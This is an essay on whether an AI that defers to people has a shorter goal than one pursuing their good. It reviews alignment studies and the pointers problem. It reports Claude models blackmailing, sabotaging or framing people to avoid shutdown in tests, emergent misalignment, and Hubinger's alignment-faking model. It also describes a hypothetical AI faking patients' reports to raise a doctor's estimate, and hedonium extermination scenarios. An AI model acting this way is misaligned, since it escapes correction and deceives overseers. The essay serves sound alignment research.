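In an early experiment, described in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model could learn decent behaviour from a very short principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". They generated 97,706 questions that probed for traits such as a desire for power, and had one model write two answers to each. A pretrained model with 175 billion parameters then chose between the answers, using one of nine wordings of the principle. The researchers used these choices to train a preference model, which scores answers, and used its scores as rewards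 to train a chatbot.

The preference model discouraged most of the bad traits nearly as well as one trained on rules written for those traits. It was also better at spotting ordinary harmful replies than a preference model trained on human feedback about helpfulness and harm. Smaller preference models, with 52 billion parameters or fewer, learned from the same choices and did rather well on ordinary harm, but they often missed the subtler traits. A short principle seems to be enough only for a model that can infer what the principle leaves out.

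The meaning a model gives to "good for humanity" is hard to check. Kundu and colleagues call this a potentially huge problem, since that meaning will depend on the culture, language and period of the texts the model learned from. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that developers may struggle to detect such a bias before releasing the model.

The principle's nine wordings refer to humanity's wellbeing, its best interests and the risks to it, but never to what people want. The experiment therefore pointed the model at a benefactor's standard of the good, using a principle about as short as one for deference would have been. Yet the chatbot's answers sounded deferential. When asked whether it had a right to its own identity, it replied that "ultimately humans should be the decision makers and be in control."

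One possible reason for this is that the idea of humanity's good the model picked up from human writing includes people running their own lives. Another is that the questions were mostly about AIs wanting things for themselves, and in those cases a benefactor and a deferential helper would both want the AI to step back. In none of the published answers does the chatbot deal with somebody who refuses something that would do them good, so we can't tell from them which kind of care it would act on.

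### Advice, stories and bad code

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared ways of changing how a model behaves when it has a chance to do wrong. Anthropic had found that Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time across three such tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

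The researchers trained the model on about 30 million tokens (words or parts of words) of similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, but this reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When they used examples in which the assistant also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with 85 million tokens of such examples it fell to about 1 per cent.

The researchers then tried new examples in which a user faced the dilemma and asked for advice, and the assistant gave a thoughtful answer in line with the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Three million tokens of this advice lowered the rate as much as the 85 million had, and the resulting model also did better on a wider audit. The quality of the answers was crucial. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate went back up to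 19 per cent.

This seems consistent with the model already having a concept of good conduct and learning from the training to use it. Advice to a stranger contains no instructions about blackmail, so the model must have generalized from one to the other through some broader concept. Similarly, training a pretrained model on documents about the constitution and fiction about admirable AIs, before teaching it to chat, reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

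Bad character spreads in the same way. A chatbot fine-tuned (trained further) on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure computer code, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Zershaaneh Qureshi's write-up of an interview with the researcher Owain Evans, whose team studies this, describes how relatively tiny changes to the training data produced models that suggested stealing cargo from ships and put Hitler's cabinet on the guest list for a historical dinner party.

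*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, a 2026 conference paper, describes 29 attempts to vary the learning rate over the course of training, all with one model and one kind of data. None produced a model that fitted the bad examples equally well but behaved better elsewhere. One explanation is that the model already has a representation of a malicious character, and adopting that character takes less change than learning to be malicious only in code, even though writing insecure code requires no extreme views on other subjects.

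If that is right, it supports the premise that references can be short, but it doesn't favour deferential care. A model trained on human writing has concepts of saints, tyrants, good servants and overbearing parents, and a short reference could pick out any of them.

### Training that doesn't spread

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, is less encouraged by the results so far. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

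Some of Kutasov and colleagues' own results fit this description. Training on near-copies of the blackmail tests improved scores on those tests but did not reduce misbehaviour in the wider audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, hardly ever resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4 also behaved better in one test when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name. Models trained on the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think".

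If a model's goal worked like a single pointer, changing it would change the model's behaviour equally under any name. When training changes behaviour more under one name than another, it seems to have altered a set of habits tied to particular circumstances, as Belrose and Pope expect of networks in general. But training on the advice data and the insecure code changed behaviour much more widely, and researchers can't yet reliably predict how widely a change will spread.

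The effect of a small change depends partly on the model's earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing how an AI should behave, then gave them ordinary fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if the earlier documents differed. The fine-tuning examples were consistent with more than one set of values, and the documents determined which set the model learned. A few demonstrations of helpful behaviour might therefore teach deference to one model and benefaction to another.

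It is also unclear how much the wider tests cover. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. Each attempt trained the target model for about 30 minutes on a single processor. The best methods significantly reduced the misbehaviour, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents had not used, to long conversations with an auditor, and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

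All of these experiments test chatbots. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a forum post, compares the situation to training a network to recognise forks. Most tests of generalisation are like showing it a new fork of a similar design. A harder test would be to show it a wooden fork with two tines, photographed from below through a glass table. The post likens training a chatbot and hoping that it will run the world well to this harder test. Christiano and Soares argued about an AI that has already taken power, which is at least as far from anything in these experiments as running the world is.

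### From a small change to a short goal

Even if a small change affected a model's behavior everywhere, that would be only indirect evidence that the model's new goal is short. The size of a change measures how far the new disposition is from the old one. A one-line amendment can reverse the effect of a forty-page contract, but the contract is still forty pages long. The Qwen model that learned from 26 bytes had already been trained to follow instructions, and Claude Sonnet 4 had been trained extensively to be helpful and harmless. If that earlier training had built in a long, detailed standard of good conduct, a small change could bring it into use, and the result would look the same as a pointer to human values.

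Different goals can also produce the same behaviour. Hubinger's three models all act well in training, so any of them could pass a test for blackmail. Reading what a model writes before it acts helps somewhat. In one scenario after the advice training, Claude reasoned that the company's new leaders had different priorities and wrote "That's their right", which sounds like deference. But written reasoning is still output, and it may be getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

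None of these studies compares how hard the two kinds of care are to instil. Kutasov and colleagues came closest when they tried several short instructions for generating their training examples. One, labelled "Deference", told Claude that people should make the final decisions on important matters. Others concerned honesty, openness, or respect for rules. The best instruction was longer, combined most of these themes, and ended by leaving the final decision to humans. No instruction told Claude to do people good by its own judgement, so the experiment did not compare deference with that kind of care.

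Researchers could use the method of Vergara-Browne and colleagues to make the comparison. They would collect cases like C's, in which somebody turns down something that would benefit them, and look for the shortest program that makes a pretrained model respect the refusal in, say, 95 per cent of new cases. They would then look for the shortest program that makes the same model override it. The model should not already have been trained as an assistant, because companies train assistants to do what users ask, and the comparison would then measure the effects of that training.

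Such an experiment could detect a large difference, but probably not one as small as in Carlsmith's estimate, where two concepts differ by at most about 50 bits, because both measurements would be upper bounds. If the shortest known program for deference took 4,000 bits and the shortest for benefaction took 4,050, finding a slightly shorter program for benefaction could reverse the order.

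## Whether a benefactor needs its own theory of the good

Without such an experiment, the case that deference is the shorter disposition depends on the reply's third premise, that a benefactor has to spell out its standard of the good. A benefactor would have to do that if its goal contained a full theory of what makes a life go well. But it could instead aim at a concept it already has, such as flourishing, want for other people whatever it likes itself, or care about a single quantity, such as pleasure. It isn't clear that any of these goals would require it to spell out much.

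### What a full theory has to state

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides theories of what is good for a person into three kinds. Hedonists think it is pleasure and the absence of pain. Desire theorists think it is getting what one wants. Objective-list theorists name several things, such as knowledge and friendship, whose value isn't just the pleasure they bring or the desires they satisfy. A helper would have to spell out much more to act on some of these theories than on others.

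Objective lists need the most detail. Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, defends a list of six goods: friendship and other close relationships, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, autonomy, and health. To act on this list, a helper would also have to know what counts as an achievement (Reichlin accepts collecting stamps but not counting blades of grass) and how much health is worth giving up for autonomy, which is roughly what C's case was about. Reichlin doesn't rank the six, because he thinks different people can reasonably give them different priorities, and he expects that experience may add others. If a benefactor's goal had to contain all this, it would be very long. Muehlhauser and Helm considered how to give an AI human values, found those values too complex to specify directly, and recommended theories of what people would ideally prefer.

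But a model trained on people's writing has already learned what friendship is and roughly what people will give up for it. Its goal could name the six goods and rely on its world model for the details, as a pointer to what C wants would. So the goal needs the full added complexity only if the benefactor ignores what it has learned about the good, and a training process that favours short goals wouldn't favour such a benefactor.

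Desire theories start out much shorter. In the simplest version, people are better off to the extent that they get what they currently want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how counterexamples have lengthened it. An angry boy holds a gun to his head and wants to pull the trigger to get back at his mother for forbidding him to go to a nightclub. To avoid concluding that this would be good for him, a desire theorist can count how well his desires are satisfied over his whole life. But then someone could improve their life by taking a drug that gave them no pleasure, only a strong craving every morning that they could always satisfy. The theorist can exclude this by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, such as the desire not to be an addict. But an orphan raised in a monastery may choose to remain a monk because he has no conception of life outside as a cook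 or a gardener, so the theorist counts what people would want if they were fully informed. Even then, a brilliant and fully informed mathematician could want above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that this would be the best life for her.

An instruction to defer to people gets longer in the same way. A benefactor who holds a desire theory gives people what they want because it is good for them. A deferential helper doesn't need that reason, but it still has to decide whether to hand the boy a bullet. Reichlin calls the desire theory "merely formal" because it doesn't state which ends are worth having. A pointer to people's wants can therefore be short, since the people supply the content. But each of these amendments is a rule about which wants should count, and the people being helped don't automatically supply those rules.

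### Pleasure as the only standard

Hedonism can be shorter still. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by their length and intensity. John Stuart Mill added quality, so that reading Shakespeare could be worth more than any amount of a simpler pleasure. A helper who agreed with Mill would need a way to judge quality. Critics also doubt that eating a hamburger and playing water polo share a single pleasant feeling that anyone could measure. Hedonists can answer by defining pleasure as experience that a person wants to continue, but then their standard also refers to people's wants.

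Byrnes has proposed a mechanism that would produce a hedonist benefactor more easily than a deferential one. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* traces human kindness to two innate drives. The first, sympathy, makes people feel good when they think a friend feels pleasure and bad when they think the friend is suffering. By itself, it leads to a general wish for others to feel more pleasure. The second, a drive for approval, works the same way but responds to what others feel when they are thinking about oneself. Respect for other people's preferences comes mostly from this second drive. An AI with a brain-like design would need only the first drive to become a benefactor, but would need the second before it deferred to anyone. This is a sketch of how brains might work, applied to a kind of AI that nobody has built, so it is weak evidence against the reply.

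A standard this simple needn't refer to people at all. In *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014), the mathematician Olle Häggström discusses a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. An AI whose goal is the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering converts everything it can reach into "hedonium", matter that produces pleasant experiences as efficiently as possible. Human brains are not the most efficient way to do this, so everyone probably dies. Häggström adds a worse case, in which every life contains more suffering than pleasure. The highest achievable balance would then be zero, so the AI would try to exterminate every creature that can feel.

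Bostrom suggests letting the AI have every other galaxy and keeping the Milky Way for humans and animals. Häggström shares this preference but doubts that it is consistent with giving morality great weight, since the choice affects only the Milky Way, where an enormous number of even happier beings could have lived. The exception would also make the AI's goal longer, because the goal would have to specify humans, animals and a region of space. Wanting pleasure wherever it occurs may be the shortest of these dispositions, but it is hardly a way of caring about people. If a hedonist benefactor cared about the people who exist, its goal would have to refer to them, as a deferential helper's does.

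### Flourishing as a concept the model already has

In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, Byrnes describes how a benefactor could get its standard from its world model. In his example, a sufficiently impressionable person who hears the person they most admire say that the moon is awesome might become a moon enthusiast. They might collect moon-themed cards, want to train as an astronaut and be appalled by a plan to blow up the moon. In his account, one part of the brain produces thoughts and another assigns each thought a value, roughly a weighted average of the values of the concepts in it. Raising the value of "the moon" makes the thought of collecting the cards or going there more attractive, and the thought of losing the moon unpleasant.

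Byrnes would have an AI's developers find the neural activity associated with the concept of human flourishing and assign that activity a very high value, perhaps after setting the value of everything else to zero. Nobody would have to define flourishing, because the AI will have learned the concept from human language in order to understand what people mean by the phrase.

Byrnes considered using extrapolated volition instead of flourishing, but he has no idea what it would look like in practice. The closest things to it in his mind are philosophical blog posts and thought experiments, whereas he can compare flourishing with real situations. A commenter suggested maximising the total subjective utility of all sentient beings, weighted by how conscious they are. Byrnes thought this sounded pretty great, but his method needs a single concept, and this was a complicated thought with several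 steps.

If training also attaches value to single concepts, "flourishing" has an advantage over "what people would want if they knew more and thought longer", but not over "what people want" in the everyday sense, which is at least as familiar a concept. Byrnes's preference for flourishing is therefore evidence against one demanding version of deference, while the simpler versions do about as well as flourishing.

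He also doesn't claim to know what his AI would do. He calls its concept of flourishing a not very coherent bundle of associations. It might try to stop people from becoming something other than human, since that doesn't match "human flourishing" very well. As the AI learns more, the associations could separate, and it would have to somehow decide which ones it cared about. The pointer is short partly because it leaves such questions open.

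### Wanting for others what one likes oneself

Some people who love opera give everyone opera tickets. An AI that helped people by giving them the things it likes would need a goal that referred only to its own likes and to the people it wanted to help. It will have likes whether or not it helps others, so they don't make caring more complex. But how well people would do depends entirely on what the AI likes, and one that liked gold coins would give people gold coins.

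Soares suspects that humans would help in this way. In his 2023 argument with Christiano, he imagined people meeting a young alien species. The people could grant the aliens' desires, leave them alone to mature, or teach them "the meaning of friendship", and he guessed that they would choose the last. He said he might pay five dollars to satisfy the preferences of all the world's fish, but not if the same money could satisfy them in a way that eventually led the fish to learn about friendship. A mind can care a little about what others want and still never act on it, because there is usually something similar that it likes better. Soares expected the objection that, if it took few enough resources, humans might copy the alien civilisation, grant one copy's desires and teach the other friendship. He doubted that they would do this either.

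Christiano answered by describing the situation from the aliens' side. They can communicate clearly, their preferences are about as coherent as human ones, and they are debating whether the approaching humans will murder them. He thought most helpers would consult the aliens and change tactics if they objected. He saw some utilitarians as unusual exceptions who, without reflection, might help in a way that most people would consider as bad as murder.

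Christiano and Soares could both be right about humans. People push their own tastes on others, and most eventually stop when the others object. Christiano's answer works against the worst outcomes, because creatures about to die will object, but it works less well against friendship lessons, which the aliens might come to enjoy.

Two other people in the discussion suggested that a helper who gives others what it likes itself could end up deferring to them. One said his decision would depend on the golden rule. He would be more willing to teach aliens friendship if he would be glad overall to have them teach him to value something strange. The other said that by "doing right by" someone he means whatever that person would mean by "doing right by me". If a helper likes to be consulted before others help it, and wants for others what it likes itself, it will consult them before helping. This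 would take no new theory, and the goal would take hardly longer to specify than one of handing out opera tickets.

It does depend on the helper minding when others interfere with it. People mostly do, but an AI might not, because developers train AIs to accept correction. An AI that didn't care whether anyone rewrote its values might see nothing wrong with rewriting other people's.

### Counting the references

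We can compare the lengths of several goals by counting each reference as 50 bits, the upper limit Carlsmith gave for an average pointer in *Scheming AIs*. The figures below are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

| What the goal refers to | What people want | Their flourishing | The helper's own likes | Pleasure anywhere | A list of six goods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whose wants or whose good | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
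| Which wants or which good | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 300 |
| Under what reflection | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| How to settle conflicts | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Total bits | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 400 |

The 50 bits for reflection could be too low. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* lists three ways in which Yudkowsky would idealise a person: they would know more, consider more arguments, and understand themselves better. If each of these needs its own reference, deference takes 300 bits. Leaving out the reflection entirely is also dangerous. In *Superintelligence 24*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book led by Katja Grace (2015), one participant considered an AI that interprets an instruction by asking what the person who gave it would agree to in some hypothetical situation. If the AI may include situations in which it tortures that person or modifies their brain,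 it can end up with any goal.

With these figures, flourishing is 100 bits shorter than deference. If training favoured short goals at the full rate, with each extra bit halving a goal's chances, flourishing would be 2^100 times likelier, or about 10^30. At a tenth of that rate the odds would be about 1,000 to 1, and at a hundredth they would be 2 to 1. But the difference itself depends on what one assumes each goal has to state:

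| Assumption | Deference | Flourishing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deference settles all four matters, flourishing only the first two | 200 | 100 |
| Both settle only the first two | 100 | 100 |
| Both settle all four | 200 | 200 |
| Deference settles only the first two, flourishing all four | 100 | 200 |
| More familiar concepts have shorter codes | 20 | 21 |
| The benefactor has to build its standard out of ten other concepts | 200 | 550 |

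The first row compares a careful version of deference with a loose version of benefaction. People talk about what their friends want without specifying how much the friends would have to reflect, and a model could use the same everyday concept. "Promote their flourishing" also leaves open whose idea of flourishing to use and what to do when one person can flourish only at another's expense. If both goals are specified loosely, or both carefully, they are the same length.

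The fifth row drops the flat rate of 50 bits, which doesn't account for "want" being a much more common word than "flourishing". Suppose a model numbers its concepts from most to least used, so that the first few dozen take about 5 bits each, while flourishing is around number 60,000 and takes 16. If all four references in deference were to concepts in the first few dozen, they would take 20 bits. Flourishing, with a 5-bit reference to the people concerned, would take 21. This estimate favors deference, since "what she would want if she knew more" is unlikely to be among the first few dozen concepts.

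The last row is the only one where the benefactor clearly has the kind of complexity that the third premise assigns to it. Even there the total is 550 bits, because the world model already contains the ten other concepts. The total would reach the thousands only if the world model were also little help with the parts.

### Where a pointer to flourishing leads

A defender of the premise could reply that a benefactor which points at flourishing doesn't really have its own standard, because humans made the concept and a model trained on their writing has learned what they mean by it. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* makes a similar point about instructions to an AI. Telling an AI to compute what is "right" isn't enough, because "right" is a word and the AI needs a question it can compute. Designers who replaced the word with their own definition of liberal democratic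 values would probably want to adjust it later, and might regret having fixed it for the next million years. Advocates of extrapolated volition say such discussions always end with asking what people would want on reflection.

Suppose someone tells an AI that they want the world to be as good as it can be, and every sort of creature to do well. Katja Grace asked whether this differs from telling it "do what I want" once the speaker adds "do what I mean". The addition seems to turn a benefactor's instruction into a deferential one. However, she also doubted that a person means something specific by every vague command. They might settle on a meaning if they thought about it for long enough, but which one would depend on further facts about their brain. To find it, an AI would have to investigate human values in much the same way as extrapolated volition requires, so the apparently short instruction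 may not save any work.

Reichlin's test for what belongs on his list also depends on people's attitudes. For something to qualify, most people must want it most of the time, welcome it once they have it, and get lasting satisfaction from it. People who have it without noticing must be able to come to appreciate it, and people who lose it must miss it deeply. Reichlin bases his judgements on the considered views of ordinary people rather than those of an ideally rational observer. To use this test to judge whether something new was good for humans, a benefactor would have to find out what humans want, enjoy and miss.

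This answer would show that a benefactor's standard can depend on human judgement, but it wouldn't make the benefactor deferential. Reichlin's conditions concern most people, and he says that a good is no less good if some reasonable individual never accepts it. A benefactor using Reichlin's test could agree that C doesn't want the amputation and still conclude that it would be good for C, because most people value their health and miss it when it is gone. Autonomy is also on Reichlin's list, so the benefactor might decide to leave C alone. But it would be weighing C's refusal against his health, whereas a deferential helper would treat the refusal as decisive.

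A benefactor can avoid this by adding a rule. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, no theory of wellbeing by itself implies what anyone should do, so a person could hold a highly elitist view of the good life and also believe that nobody may interfere with how others live. An AI with both views would tell C that he was making a mistake and leave his foot alone. The rule against interference would require at least one more reference, which would halve the AI's 100-bit lead in the first table.

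The defender could also point out that training might give an AI a standard of what is good for people that no human has ever held. The AI's world model, which it learned mostly from human writing, might then have no concept for that standard, and the goal would have to contain the standard in full. The third premise is true for such a benefactor.

But training doesn't have to produce that benefactor. Hubinger's third model, the one that fakes good behaviour, could have whichever long-term goal was shortest. A benefactor could likewise have whichever standard was shortest, as long as it led to acceptable behaviour in training. A bias towards short goals would favour a standard that people already have a word for, such as pleasure or flourishing, over the alien one.

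## The pointers problem: people value things as they picture them

Counting 50 bits for a reference to "flourishing" or "what people want" assumes that the AI's world model contains the concept in the form people have it. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth, a theoretical alignment researcher, gave a reason to doubt this. He argued that people value things as they picture them, and that an AI that pictures the world differently may have nothing that matches those things. At the time, he thought this was the main conceptual barrier to alignment.

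### A hidden genocide and unhappy ghosts

Suppose an AI tries to find out what someone values by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. One world contains a genocide in a country that rarely makes the news. The pictures probably won't show the genocide unless the AI already knows that it matters, so the person will rank that world the same as one where nobody is being killed. A few pictures may include a news broadcast about mass graves, and the person will rank those worlds low. The AI may then learn that people object to news coverage of genocide rather than to genocide itself.

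The judge wanted no genocide to happen, which is different from wanting not to hear about one. People care about strangers they will never meet, and they care whether a smiling friend is actually happy. So the AI should aim at the good itself instead of the person's estimate of it.

But it is less clear what the AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, so faking evidence of happy ghosts wouldn't give them what they want. But there are no ghosts. In the genocide case, the AI could look past the person's beliefs to the facts. It can't do that here, because the value makes sense only within those beliefs.

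### The formula

Wentworth's stand-in for a human is an ideal decision-maker with a causal model of the world, which consists of variables X and the influences between them. Most of these are latent variables, quantities that the person infers and never directly observes. Another person's happiness is one, but so is a tree, since the eye receives only light and the brain infers the tree. If we write H for the person's model, they choose the action a with the highest value of

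E_H[ u(X) | do(A = a) ]

Here u(X) is how good things are when the variables have the values X. The "do" means the person takes the action, rather than learning that it happened. E_H is the average over everything H treats as possible, weighted by probability.

The inputs to u are variables in H, so u is undefined for a world described in other terms. An AI's model will have its own variables, Y, so the AI needs a function that turns Y into X before it can use its better predictions to help the person. The pointers problem is to find what, if anything, in the AI's model or in the world corresponds to each of the person's latent variables, and to define "corresponds".

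An observer can't find the answer by watching what the person does. To choose between two actions, people only need to know how the actions would change u, so they never work out most of u. Their choices depend on their estimates of the latent variables, even when those estimates are wrong. An observer also can't tell from those choices how much people value the happiness of someone they can't affect.

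Real people are further from this ideal than the formula suggests. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that human values are mostly implicit, and that evolution produced them at different times and for different contexts, so no single utility function can represent them. If so, the AI's task is harder, because it has to work out what kind of thing it is translating as well as how to translate it. In *Locating values in the space of possibilities*, the philosopher Sara Aronowitz argues that what creatures like us care about may not be fully separable from how we divide up the possibilities. If so, an AI could not copy a person's values without also copying the person's way of seeing things.

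### Two models of the same clinic

Abram Demski's follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), gives a more ordinary example than ghosts. People talk about depression as a hidden condition that causes symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that strongly reinforce one another. Demski imagines people who can only think of depression as a hidden condition, and who ask for help from an AI that models all the links between symptoms but has no variable for depression.

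Here is a made-up example of how this could go wrong. A doctor believes that half the patients at her clinic are depressed. In her model, a depressed patient has a 90 per cent chance of being sleepless and, independently, a 90 per cent chance of feeling hopeless. For other patients, each chance is 10 per cent. She therefore expects 41 per cent of patients to have both symptoms, 41 per cent to have neither, 9 per cent to be only sleepless, and 9 per cent to feel only hopeless.

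In the AI's model, half the patients are sleepless, and sleeplessness itself makes people hopeless. Under this model, 82 per cent of those who can't sleep are hopeless, compared with 18 per cent of those who can. These figures give exactly the same four percentages, so a survey of the patients can't show which model is right.

The clinic can afford either a drug that cures sleeplessness or a therapy that cures hopelessness but doesn't help with sleep. The doctor wants whichever leaves fewer patients depressed. A trial of the drug could separate the two models, because she expects half the treated patients to go on feeling hopeless and the AI expects only 18 per cent. Suppose the trial shows that the AI is right. It still has to decide what to count:

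| What counts as depression | Depressed after the drug | Depressed after the therapy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The hidden condition in the doctor's model | 50% | 50% |
| Hopelessness | 18% | 0% |
| Either symptom | 18% | 50% |
| Both symptoms together | 0% | 0% |

The therapy is better if depression means hopelessness, and the drug is better if depression means having either symptom. The AI can predict every patient's symptoms as well as anyone could and still not know which treatment the doctor should want. If it relies on her model, it will wrongly conclude that neither treatment helps, but its own model has no definition of the depression she wants to reduce. Wentworth's general argument ends in the same dilemma.

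With much less effort, the AI could also persuade every patient to report sound sleep and good spirits. If the doctor didn't know about this, she would put each patient's chance of being depressed at about 1 per cent instead of 50. Her estimate of how well things were going would be close to its maximum, though nobody would be any better. An AI that optimises her estimate will look for the easiest way to raise it, and changing what she sees is often easier than treating her patients.

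Wentworth considers having people rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures of the results. This would work for someone with unlimited computing power, an accurate model and a clear idea of where each action fits into it. But the doctor would have to predict what the actions would do, and some might not fit into her model. Wentworth gives the example of a premodern thinker judging a proposal for genetic engineering.

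### When an AI's own concepts change

The same thing can happen to one mind when it learns something. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considered an AI whose designers define its goal in terms of its first model of the world. They might want it to keep a room at a certain temperature, which classical physics defines by the movement of atoms. If the AI then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it has to work out what its goal now means before it can plan. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis. Designers could avoid it by defining the goal in terms of the AI's own sense data, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejected this because designers care about the world itself.

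De Blanc proposed building a map φ from the new model's states to the old model's states. If U was the old goal, the AI values a new state s at U(φ(s)), so it translates s into a state of the old model and uses that state's value. A program finds φ, along with a map in the other direction, by making the two models match as closely as possible. Translating a state into the other model, predicting an action's effect there, and translating the result back should give nearly the same answer as predicting the effect directly. The two models should also predict nearly the same sense data. The method depends only on the models' structure, so renaming the states makes no difference.

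In the test case, an AI believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end, then discovers that there are five cells. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end cell with the old cell at that end, and the cell next to it with the old cell in the same position. It split the new middle cell about evenly between the two old middle cells. The AI therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect. But if its goal had been to stand in the second cell from the left, it would now value the middle cell about half as much as the second cell, and it isn't clear that anyone who wanted the original goal would agree.

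De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models. But it still matters for the length of a pointer, because the procedure takes about a page to write down no matter how many concepts it translates. *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems* (Goldstone and Rogosky, 2002) similarly presents an algorithm that matches one person's concepts with another's by comparing how each concept relates to the rest of its own system. So a translation rule doesn't need a separate entry for everything people value.

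A short rule may still translate wrongly. At the clinic, the AI could assign each patient the doctor's probability of depression for someone with the same symptoms, which is 99 per cent with both symptoms, 50 per cent with one and 1 per cent with neither. By this rule, 10 per cent of patients would be depressed after the drug and 26 per cent after the therapy, so the AI would choose the drug. The rule looks reasonable, but the doctor worked out those probabilities for untreated patients, using a model that the trial has refuted. Nobody has asked her whether she accepts the rule.

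### Asking whose translation it is

Demski thought that the choice of translation should itself depend on the person. In his discussion with Wentworth, he started from the perspective of someone about to get help from an AI. If the AI believes that the moon is made of blue cheese, she has good reason not to trust its plans, even if it understands her values perfectly, so she wouldn't choose to combine her values with its beliefs. He proposed that the AI should also learn her prior, meaning what she believes before seeing the evidence and so how she would respond to it. If the AI's track record would convince her to trust its model, then an AI reasoning from her prior will trust that model too, so the AI can still use the model.

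Many people disliked this idea when Demski first suggested it, since human beliefs are full of mistakes. He answered that the AI should use the prior people would endorse on reflection, which may be impossible to extract from their brains or behaviour. People have already had the experience of valuing something and then finding out that it doesn't exist, and the AI should learn which ways of handling this they would approve of.

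Demski's follow-up restates this as a target for the AI, which should maximise people's values according to models that people believe track what they care about. For example, if a psychiatrist had won a Nobel prize for a new theory of depression, the doctor might trust the psychiatrist's judgement of who is depressed more than her own. She could trust an AI in the same way if she had good reason to think that its estimates follow the truth as she understands it. If the AI only had to agree with her estimates, it could succeed by fooling her.

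Demski also gave a more serious version of the ghost example. In it, nearly everyone in a society tries to keep the ghosts of their ancestors happy, and people give this as their reason for being honest, working hard and not murdering their relatives. When they learn that there are no ghosts, they could keep the rules and drop the explanation. They could give up everything the ghosts had justified and keep what was left, such as physical pleasure and dancing. Or they could try to work out which of these things they would have come to value anyway. They don't trust their first reaction to be right, so an AI that could predict it perfectly still wouldn't know what to do for them.

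One commenter found this contrived, because most of a person's motives don't involve ghosts, so somebody who protects their family will probably go on doing so. Another said that people who light incense for ghosts may also like incense, or like doing what their neighbours do, which leaves the AI something to help with. Both are probably right that total collapse is rare, but the doctor's problem doesn't depend on one. Her patients really are suffering, and the question is only which part of their suffering she meant.

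Demski would like an AI to fail gracefully when no good translation exists, rather than act on the best of several bad ones. Wentworth thought there is probably a general way to match concepts, as long as it can report an error when nothing matches. He agreed that there is no obviously correct way to handle those errors.

### Kosoy's formal answer

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of learning agents, thought Wentworth's account overlooked the fact that people learn. Someone who is still learning has many hypotheses about the world rather than one fixed model. Their values have to make sense under all of these hypotheses, including the ones that turn out to be false.

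In Kosoy's proposal, the person starts with a coarse model O, which has a set of states, a reward r for each state, and rules about how one state leads to another. The rules are deliberately loose so that many worlds could satisfy them. Each detailed hypothesis h has its own states and an interpretation map φ_h, which assigns every detailed state to a state of O without breaking O's rules. The reward for a detailed state s is r(φ_h(s)).

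This resembles de Blanc's formula, but every hypothesis comes with its map, so finding out which one is true causes no crisis. The doctor's coarse model might contain only "depressed" and "well", with a few loose rules for how people move between them. She could come to believe only theories of psychiatry that already specify which of their conditions count as depressed.

The AI would use the person's prior as well as their rewards, as Demski wanted. The person already acts almost optimally by that prior, but Kosoy argues that the AI could still do better because it has other ways to observe and act. One of them is a computer it can program, which in effect lets it consider a wider range of hypotheses.

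Kosoy's model shows that an agent can consistently value latent variables without knowing the true model in advance. It doesn't provide the maps, which somebody still has to get from the person. It also leaves open what we can expect an agent to learn when two hypotheses predict the same observations. The doctor faces this problem if some of her hypotheses count either symptom as depression and others count only hopelessness, because no data about patients will help her choose.

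### Natural abstractions

This matters much less if an AI's concepts usually match ours. Wentworth himself thought many do. Trees, for example, occur all over the Earth, and examining one tells you something about the others, so an alien with a very different world model could notice the pattern and find it useful. The natural abstraction hypothesis, as Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan summarise it in *Natural Abstractions* (2023), is that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions.

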